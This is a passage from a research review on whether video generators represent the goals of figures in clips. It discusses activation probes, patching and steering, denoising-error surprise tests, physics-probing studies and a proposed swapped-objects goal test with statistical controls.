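To find out whether a generator represents the goal of an agent in a clip, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the clip. They have to show both that the activations contain information about the goal and that the model uses this information to continue the video.

### Reading a property with a probe

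Take the tiled floor again, where a figure is heading for target A or target B. To train a probe, a researcher runs many such clips through a network whose weights stay fixed, saves one layer's activations for each clip as a list of numbers h, and labels each list with the figure's true target. The simplest probe is linear:

P(target is A) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b until the probabilities match the labels, and the researcher then tests the probe on new clips.

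An accurate probe shows that the activations predict the target, but not that the network uses this information. Suppose one number in h rises whenever the figure is heading for A, but all later layers ignore it. The probe would be right every time, yet changing that number would not affect the video.

The probe may also be inferring the target itself. The frames show the figure's steps and the position of the wall, so a flexible probe could pick these up from the activations and work out the target even if the network has not. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, by training the same probe on the network's input for comparison, and by retraining it on shuffled labels to see how much it can memorise. The network computes each layer from its inputs, so a layer can never contain more information about the target than the inputs do, but it can put that information in a form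 that is easier to extract.

### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe detects. The crudest kind adds random noise to a layer. If the video gets worse, the layer matters, but not necessarily because it encodes the property in question.

Patching is more specific. The researcher copies some of the model's activations from a clip in which the figure is heading for B and inserts them while the model is continuing a clip in which the figure is heading for A. Another method is to shift the activations along the probe's direction w. If the activations encode the goal and steer the video, either change should send the figure to B and leave the rest of the scene as it was.

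### Physics inside three video generators

The closest evidence from video generators is about physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could use activations from small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no activations for a video that already exists. Esmati and colleagues therefore ran generation backwards from finished clips, following the model's predicted velocity in 100 small steps until they reached noise and recording the activations at every layer. They then trained linear probes on 60% of the clips from two benchmarks and tested the probes on the rest.

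Probes on Wan's layers classified an average of 81.3% of the clips correctly when the video was halfway between noise and clean. The same kind of probe reached 71.4% on V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of a video in its own internal code and doesn't generate video. All three generators beat V-JEPA 2 on average. Probes on the compressed video that enters the generator got 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that denoising itself builds the physical information, and they say in their subtitle that video models "know more than they show".

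If this is true of physics, it could also be true of goals, and a generator that draws aimless characters might still represent their goals. But Esmati and colleagues don't compare the probe results with videos that the same models generated of the same events. Their evidence that video models break physical laws comes from other work, including Kang and colleagues' experiments with coloured balls. Recognising an impossible event in a complete video may also be much easier than generating a possible one from a single picture.

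The method would need to change before it could be used to probe for goals. The probe receives activations from a complete clip, and because the backward path from clip to noise is deterministic, even the final noise is specific to that clip. High accuracy at a high noise level therefore doesn't show that the model predicts how the clip will end. A goal probe trained this way could infer the goal from the figure's final position.

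Esmati and colleagues also added noise to each of Wan's 30 layers in turn during generation and used their probes to score the resulting videos. Noise in the early layers did the most damage, peaking around layers 3 to 5, whereas the probes performed best at layer 22. They suggest that the network establishes physical structure in its early layers and that this structure becomes easy to read in later ones. But noise added to an early layer passes through every later layer and could spoil the video in many ways, so this doesn't show that Wan uses the information the probes read. They call their results correlational, with partial causal evidence.

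### The ranking depends on the probe

The comparison with V-JEPA depends on the kind of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested layers at four depths in several models, including a 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video. Their probes included a linear probe, applied to activations averaged over the whole clip, and an attentive probe, which could compare different moments and places in the clip.

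The table gives each model's score at its best layer. On IntPhys2, a model gets a scene right only if it scores both possible clips higher than both impossible ones, so random scoring would succeed one time in six. On MVP, it has to classify both clips in a matched pair correctly, so guessing would succeed one time in four.

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
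|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

LTX-Video is close to the top on IntPhys2 and first on MVP with a linear probe, but last on both with an attentive probe. The claim that generators hold more physical information than V-JEPA may therefore depend partly on the use of linear probes. In both studies, the information is easiest to read in the middle or later layers, so a search for goals could start there.

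### Comparing a probe with the model's own estimate

At every step, a denoising model computes an estimate of the clean sample from its activations and the noisy input, so together these must contain all the information in the estimate. If a probe on a layer predicts the outcome better than a rough reading of the estimate does, the layer may contain information about the outcome that the estimate lacks, or the probe may just be better at extracting information that both contain.

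In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in models that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into the movements of a skeleton. He mostly did not find it. A program can calculate a skeleton's balance or falling speed exactly from its joint positions, which is hard to do from pixels. He recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of MDM and 3,000 from MotionDiffuse.

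The usual comparison did suggest that MDM's layers hold more information about the finished motion's balance than its clean-sample estimate does. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step version predicted that balance with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Calculating the balance directly from the estimate gave 0.78, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.72.

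Ghorbani then gave the estimate and the layer equally flexible readouts, tuned both in the same way, and measured what the layer added:

gain from the layer = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate)

| Property of the finished motion | Model | Estimate | Layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
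| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

For balance, the layer added nothing. The method was sensitive enough to detect an artificial signal that Ghorbani planted in the layer, which should have raised R² by only 0.005. The one clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall. MDM's layers held some information about it that the estimate didn't yet show, but the advantage shrank to less than 0.02 by 60% of the way through. MotionDiffuse's gain was smaller and disappeared in one of two repeat analyses.

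These models draw skeletons, so the result may not carry over to video, and a better readout of the layers could still find more. But Ghorbani also used a real video model, Wan, to test a claim by Esmati and colleagues that the compressed video it receives contains no physical information. According to his reconstruction, their baseline averaged the compressed video over time, which loses the order of events. Suppose a ball should pass through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 but instead jumps through 1, 3, 2 and 4. The average position is 2.5 in both cases, but the step sizes add up to 3 in the normal clip and 5 in the impossible one.

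Ghorbani therefore gave a linear probe the size of the frame-to-frame change in each part of the picture. The probe picked out the possible video in 77.9% of pairs, compared with 52.1% for the averaged version, so the information was there before Wan's denoising network ran. The network may still make it much easier to use, since this probe got only about 62% right when judging clips one at a time. According to Ghorbani, Kneifl and colleagues (2026) likewise found with linear probes that speed, momentum and gravity are easier to read from a video model's activations than from its noisy input.

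A goal probe needs the same control. In the maze experiments, Newman and colleagues could already see most of an elf's route in Wan's clean-sample estimate after 5 of 40 steps. A probe on Wan's layers at that point would probably predict where the elf was going, but it might only be reading the elf's final position from the picture Wan was about to produce. To show that the layers hold something more, the probe would have to predict the destination better than an equally well-tuned readout of the estimate.

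### How much of the future is in the current frame?

If a model that generates video in order represents where a character is going, its current activations should help to predict later frames.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Mirai*, looked for information about future frames in a small version of Wan converted to generate short groups of frames in sequence. They trained a small network to reconstruct a future frame from the generator's activations for the current group. The reconstructions stayed close to the current frame, which suggests that the activations contained little information about what came next.

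They then added a training objective that made the small generator match its current activations to those of a larger version of Wan, which processed each finished video, including the later frames. After this training, future frames were easier to reconstruct at all three layers and all three distances tested, up to a little over two seconds ahead. The score for character consistency in 30-second videos also rose from 84.9 to 88.5. Part of the benefit came from learning from a bigger model. On a general quality benchmark for five-second videos, the score rose from 83.8 to 84.1 when the large model couldn't use later frames, and to 84.6 when it could.

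This is some evidence against the view that prediction by itself makes a model represent purposes, because the extra objective would have had less to add if ordinary training had already filled the activations with information about the future. But the evidence is indirect. The converted model had learned partly by imitating a larger model, not purely by predicting the next frame. Reconstructing the whole picture is also a poor way to detect goals. As in denoising, the best single guess averages the possible futures, and a person may fill only a small part of the frame. The activations could encode an 80% chance of one destination and a 20% chance of another with little effect on the reconstruction. Yu and colleagues found that the reconstruction from their improved model resembled the average of four different continuations.

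### Subgoals in models that predict behaviour

Models that predict actions instead of pictures provide much better evidence about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained networks from scratch on recordings of agents that had to visit coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and irrelevant colours. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots that had to control their joints at every moment. The networks were trained to predict each agent's next action and, as a secondary task, its next observation. The data contained no rewards and no labels for the places an agent was trying to reach.

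In the grid world, linear probes could nevertheless read the agent's current subgoal from the activations. They gave the correct colour a higher probability as the agent's movements provided more evidence, as expected from the sum over goals.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could control the model through its activations. They kept the network fixed and trained one matrix U for each colour, which changed the activations e at a chosen layer:

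new e = e + U·e

When the team switched on the matrix for blue, the network's predicted actions took the agent to the blue place. By switching between matrices, the team got the agent to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in the training data, with a high success rate. The control worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could decode the subgoal right up to the last layer.

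The matrices are a weak point in this evidence, because the team trained them with the correct subgoal labels, on data from agents that performed better than those in the original training set. Training the matrices this way could have created a control that the network doesn't normally use. In a further experiment that partly answers this concern, a second network learned to produce its own matrices without labels, and it switched between them at almost exactly the moments when the robot's subgoal changed. This structure disappeared when the team trained the two networks together instead of keeping the original one fixed. So training on prediction had apparently already organised the original network around subgoals.

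This is the clearest support here for the claim that a model can learn goals from prediction alone. But conditions were much more favourable than in ordinary video, because every agent in the data was pursuing one of a few subgoals and the main training loss covered only the agent's actions. A video generator's loss covers the whole picture, and the model doesn't receive the agent's actions.

### A language model on a grid

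A stated goal can be readable without being easy to control. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B steer an agent to a goal square on grids written as text. They trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations.

On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The neural network probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Because the prompt contained the whole grid, this shows that the model kept a rough copy of the goal's location, not that it inferred a goal from anyone's behaviour.

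Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. They compare this with 25% for guessing among four moves, but that baseline is weak because anyone who knew the rough direction of the goal could do much better. The best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%.

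The team replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced activations in all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. The model may store the goal in many places, so that the others still determine its moves when one is changed. Or the probes may have found a copy that the model wasn't using. In either case, a successful probe would have been a poor guide to changing the agent's behaviour.

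### A probe for a depicted agent's goal

None of these studies probes a video generator for the goal of a person or character in the video, and none cites a study that does. Such an experiment looks feasible. Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world would be a convenient starting point. Researchers could render the agents' journeys as video and train a small frame-by-frame generator on them without captions, so any information about the goal would have to come from the agent's behaviour.

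Researchers could use the tiled floor to test a linear probe. They could train it on open floors and on floors where the wall has a gap at each end, then test it on a floor where only the left-hand gap is open. After the same three steps as before, the probability of A should be about 88% on the training floors but only 50% on the new one. A probe that reads only the last step would still favour A. The researchers would also need to run the same probe on the raw frames and on the clean-sample estimate, to check that the generator's layers add information.

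They could then shift the activations from "A" towards "B" and let the model continue. On the floor with two gaps, the figure should turn right, go through the far gap and come back to B. With the same shift on the floor with one gap, the figure should still go left, but once through the gap it should walk past A to B. If the activations encoded only "move right", the shift would send the figure the wrong way on the one-gap floor. As a comparison, random shifts of the same size should not send the figure to B more often than usual.

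If the probe worked but the shift did nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. The generator might contain the goal information without using it, or it might store the goal across several layers, as GPT-OSS-20B perhaps does. The researchers would have to repeat the shift at several layers at once before concluding that the figure's route doesn't depend on a represented goal.

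## How to test for goals apart from surface patterns

A test of surprise compares a model's error on two finished clips that differ in one respect, as Xie and colleagues did with forward and reversed clips. The test needs only the error that training reduces, so researchers don't have to label activations, as they would for probing, or have the model generate video. To test for goals, the clips would differ in whether a figure keeps pursuing its earlier target.

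### Measuring surprise

For a model that predicts what comes next, surprise is the distance between the prediction and the frames that follow. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculate it as

surprise at time t = |prediction from C frames starting at t − what the next M frames contain|

where the bars stand for the total absolute difference. The calculation then moves along the clip, two frames at a time. Garrido and colleagues found that the average over the clip works best for comparing two matched clips. For judging a clip on its own, the largest single value works better, because the average also depends on how complicated the scene is.

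A denoising model usually has no "next frame" to get wrong. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use the denoising error instead. For a flow-matching model, with x as the clean clip, this is

surprise(x) = average over noise levels and noise draws of |v(x_t, t) − (noise − x)|²

Yuan and colleagues use ten evenly spaced noise levels and the same noise for both clips of a pair. Sharing the noise matters because some random draws are much harder to remove than others. Suppose the error on each clip has a standard deviation of 5 units across draws, and the clips' average errors differ by 1 unit. With separate noise for each clip, a single comparison ranks the clips correctly only 56% of the time. If the two errors correlate at 0.99 when the noise is shared, that rises to 92%.

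The averaged denoising error is an approximate stand-in for how improbable the model makes a clip. This is convenient for testing goals, because two clips with the same opening and different endings satisfy

log p(opening, ending 1) − log p(opening, ending 2) = log p(ending 1 | opening) − log p(ending 2 | opening)

The probability of the shared opening cancels, so comparing whole clips also compares their endings given what the figure did before. In practice, noise in the earlier frames hides what the figure did, so it is better to add noise only to the ending if the model accepts clean earlier frames.

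### What surprise has shown about physics

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, which predicts learned features instead of pixels, on pairs of possible and impossible events. Its prediction error was larger for the impossible event in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. The figure was 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned feature space is enough for a model to learn to understand intuitive physics, without built-in knowledge of objects.

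The scores somewhat overstate performance, because the team chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best result on each property. V-JEPA also showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on GRASP's tests of solidity and collisions, which is a reason for caution about goal tests that use walls.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then built *IntPhys 2*, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The table gives the accuracy they report on the old and new versions, where chance is 50%.

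| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned features | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned features | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

Cosmos-4B predicts video compressed by an autoencoder, much as Wan does, and it did well on the old benchmark. The contrast between features and pixels is therefore less clear than the comparison with VideoMAEv2 suggests. Every model scored close to chance on the new benchmark.

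In December 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* described a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and three comparison models scored 52% to 54%. The study used none of Garrido and colleagues' three benchmarks, so it wasn't a strict replication. One comparison model was Garrido and colleagues' own network trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos, which had scored over 70% on every property in the original IntPhys. Much of the drop therefore comes from the harder test rather than from the children's point of view. The surprise curves for possible and impossible clips were also nearly identical, so small irrelevant differences could decide which average was higher.

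The results most relevant to generators come from Yuan and colleagues, who tested twelve denoising models on simulated scenes such as a swinging pendulum and a waving cloth. HunyuanVideo did best, but it still had a lower error on the impossible clip than on the possible one in 43.6% of pairs, averaged over the scenes. On the original IntPhys, it was wrong in 30.5% of pairs, while the eight other models tested there were wrong in 44% to 51%.

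HunyuanVideo's error rates vary widely around its average, with 22% for the pendulum and 77% for the waving cloth. A rate well above 50% means something made the impossible clips easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events can be visually simpler. In one of their impossible clips, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, and still cloth is presumably easier to denoise than moving cloth. A goal test would have the same problem if the figure moved less in one ending than in the other.

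### Locating surprise within the frame

An average over the whole frame can miss the model's response to a small figure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) measures surprise only where and when the two clips visibly differ. It marks the first frame in which the relevant object looks different, then outlines the area that differs in each later frame.

They applied the method to a small V-JEPA model partway through training on video from infants' head cameras. The localised and whole-frame scores disagreed about which clip was more surprising in 28.7% of 150 pairs. The localised score alone was right in 24 pairs and the whole-frame score alone in 19. Each score was right in fewer than half of all pairs (47% for localised and 44% for whole-frame), so these results don't show that localised scores are more accurate. They do show that a correct whole-frame score can come from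 parts of the picture unrelated to the event. On one group of tests, about continuous object motion, the accuracy of a model trained on other infant footage fell from about 80% with the whole-frame score to 54% with the localised one.

In some pairs, the error in the region of the violation was larger for the possible clip than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this may be because an object was moving there in the possible clip but absent from the impossible one. A goal test can reduce this problem by showing the same figure moving in both endings and measuring the error over a region that covers its position in both. The same approach works for a denoising model, because its error is a sum over positions in the compressed video.

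### The swapped-objects test

This test adapts Woodward's infant study to the error of a video generator.

 

A test clip shows a figure at the bottom of the picture, with object A to its left and object B to its right. The figure goes to A three times, and the clip cuts back to the starting point after each trip. The objects then swap places. In one ending, the figure takes a new path to A, now on the right. In the other, it takes its old path to the left and reaches B. If the model represents A as the figure's goal, the old path to B should produce more surprise, even though it looks more like the earlier trips.

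The earlier trips and the final one have to fit into one clip. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, LTX-Video took 161 frames, enough for three earlier trips of 40 frames each and a final trip of 41. The prompt should describe the scene without naming a target.

One ending may simply be harder to denoise than the other. Bordes and colleagues deal with the same problem in physics by using sets of four clips, in which each outcome is possible in one scene and impossible in the other. A ball that rolls straight on, for instance, is possible on an open path but not where a brick blocks the way. The goal test can use the same two endings after two different histories, one with three trips to A and one with three trips to B. Writing S for surprise, the crossed score is

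C = [S(ends at B) − S(ends at A)] after trips to A + [S(ends at A) − S(ends at B)] after trips to B

Suppose the ending at A has a basic error of 0.90, the ending at B has a basic error of 1.00, and going to the "wrong" object adds 0.04 to the error.

| Earlier trips | Surprise when the figure ends at A | Surprise when it ends at B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| To B | 0.94 | 1.00 |

If the two histories are scored separately, the model passes after trips to A and fails after trips to B, which looks like chance. The crossed score, 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08, shows the effect of the history. A model that expected the figure to repeat its earlier direction would have a negative score.

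Each pair of histories gives one crossed score, and a model that ignores the history should have a positive score in about half of the pairs. With 200 independent pairs, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points, so a result of 57% or more would be unlikely to be chance. If the model's true rate were 60%, a test of this size would detect it about four times in five. At a true rate of 55%, it would do so less than one time in three, so a result near 50% wouldn't rule out a weak effect.

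### Controls

A should start on the right in half of the scenes. The two objects should also swap colours and shapes between scenes, so that the target doesn't usually have the same colour or shape.

Researchers could also measure how much a change of colour alone affects the model. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a model's surprise when an object changes colour with its surprise when the object jumps to another place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) makes the same comparison in two small models that predict the effects of actions. In a simple two-room world, a jump produced 7.5 times as much surprise as a colour change in one model but only 1.3 times as much in the other. A goal test on a model like the second could easily measure its response to colour instead.

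**Path length.** Both paths should be the same length, with movement at the same speed. A separate set of scenes should put A farther away than B, because two of the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested usually predicted a move to the nearer object.

The crossed score can't exclude a rule such as "whatever touched the red object will touch it again". Researchers should therefore repeat the test but replace the figure with a ball, which isn't an agent, and show something pushing it. Treger and Ullman cite evidence that infants attribute goals to unfamiliar objects that move by themselves, so the ball mustn't start on its own. A model that represents goals should score clearly higher for the figure than for the ball, whereas a model that follows the colour rule should score the same for both. With 200 pairs for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points.

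**Irrelevant differences.** Bordes and colleagues rendered some scenes several times with small changes, such as moving clouds, to see how much the changes affect a model's surprise. A goal test needs the same check. An untrained copy of the network should also score about 50% on the test. Researchers should choose the noise levels and other settings on separate practice scenes, so that they don't pick settings that happen to give the best result on the test scenes.

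### Three further tests

**One test removes an obstacle.** A figure repeatedly goes around a wall to reach an object, and then the wall disappears. In one ending the figure goes straight to the object, and in the other it takes the old detour. Gandhi and colleagues also used a version in which the object starts closer in the detour ending, so that the detour takes no longer than the direct path.

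A preference for the straight path doesn't show that a model infers goals, because a model that moves figures straight to the nearest object would show the same preference. The test also needs a control, based on Gergely's experiment, in which the figure earlier made the same detours with no wall in the way. A model that infers goals should predict an efficient path less strongly after these needless detours. Gandhi and colleagues' next-frame network passed the simpler straight-path test but not this comparison.

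**One test blocks the figure's usual route.** In the earlier trips, the figure starts left whether it is going to A or B. A wall then closes the left side. B is now nearby on the right, and the only way to A is through a gap beyond B. Both routes start to the right, so repeating the old direction favours neither. If a model represents the goal, its surprise should be lower for the long route to A after trips to A, and for the short walk to B after trips to B.

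**Changing an internal goal signal.** If a probe has found activations that seem to encode the target, researchers can shift them from "A" to "B" without changing any frames, then measure surprise at both endings again. A and B should lie behind the same gap so that the routes to them start out identical. Changing a goal signal should affect surprise mainly after the routes separate, whereas changing a signal for "left" or "right" should also increase surprise on the shared part of the route. Random shifts serve as a comparison, as in the probe experiment.

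The table shows which ending should produce less surprise under each explanation. In every row except the one for the pushed ball, the figure made the earlier trips itself. Where there are two objects, those trips all lead to A. The usual-ending column assumes that the two objects are equally common targets in the training data.

| Test | Goal representation | Repeats direction | Nearest object | Usual ending |
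|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swap, equal distances | New path to A | Old path to B | No difference | No difference |
| Objects swap, A farther away | New path to A | Old path to B | Old path to B | No difference |
| Objects swap, pushed ball | Old path to B, or no difference | Old path to B | No difference | No difference |
| Wall removed | Straight path | Old detour | Straight path | No difference |
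| No wall from the start | Little or no difference | Old detour | Straight path | No difference |
| Usual route blocked | Long way round to A | No difference | Short walk to B | No difference |
| Internal signal changed to B | Changes from A to B | No change | No change | No change |

A model that passes the swap test but fails the blocked-route test may represent the target without being able to compute how the figure could get there.

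### Limits of surprise tests

Low surprise may only mean that the pixels are familiar or easy to denoise. The crossed score removes a fixed difference between two endings, but not a difference that depends on the history. For example, after trips to a red object, a red object at the end of the path may be easier to denoise whatever the figure is doing. This makes the comparison with the pushed ball especially important.

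A model may also process a finished clip well without being able to generate a similar one. Yuan and colleagues compared their ranking of models with people's ratings of the physics in videos the models generated. The correlation was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. Researchers should therefore also have the model continue the opening frames and count how often the figure goes to each object.

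Simple shapes on a plain floor may be too unlike the training footage for a failure to reveal much about how the model handles people. Both endings of the swap test can also be filmed with real people, whereas physics researchers have to simulate most impossible events. An actor could reach for a cup three times and then, after someone swaps the positions of the cup and the sponge, reach for either one. Two takes never match exactly, so filmed pairs would be less precise than animated ones. A result that held for both kinds of clip would be more convincing than a result from either alone.

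Outsiders can't get the error values that these tests need from closed models such as Veo, so they can only generate continuations and count where the figure goes. The developers could run the surprise tests themselves, and Yuan and colleagues suggest their physics version as a way for companies to monitor models during training.
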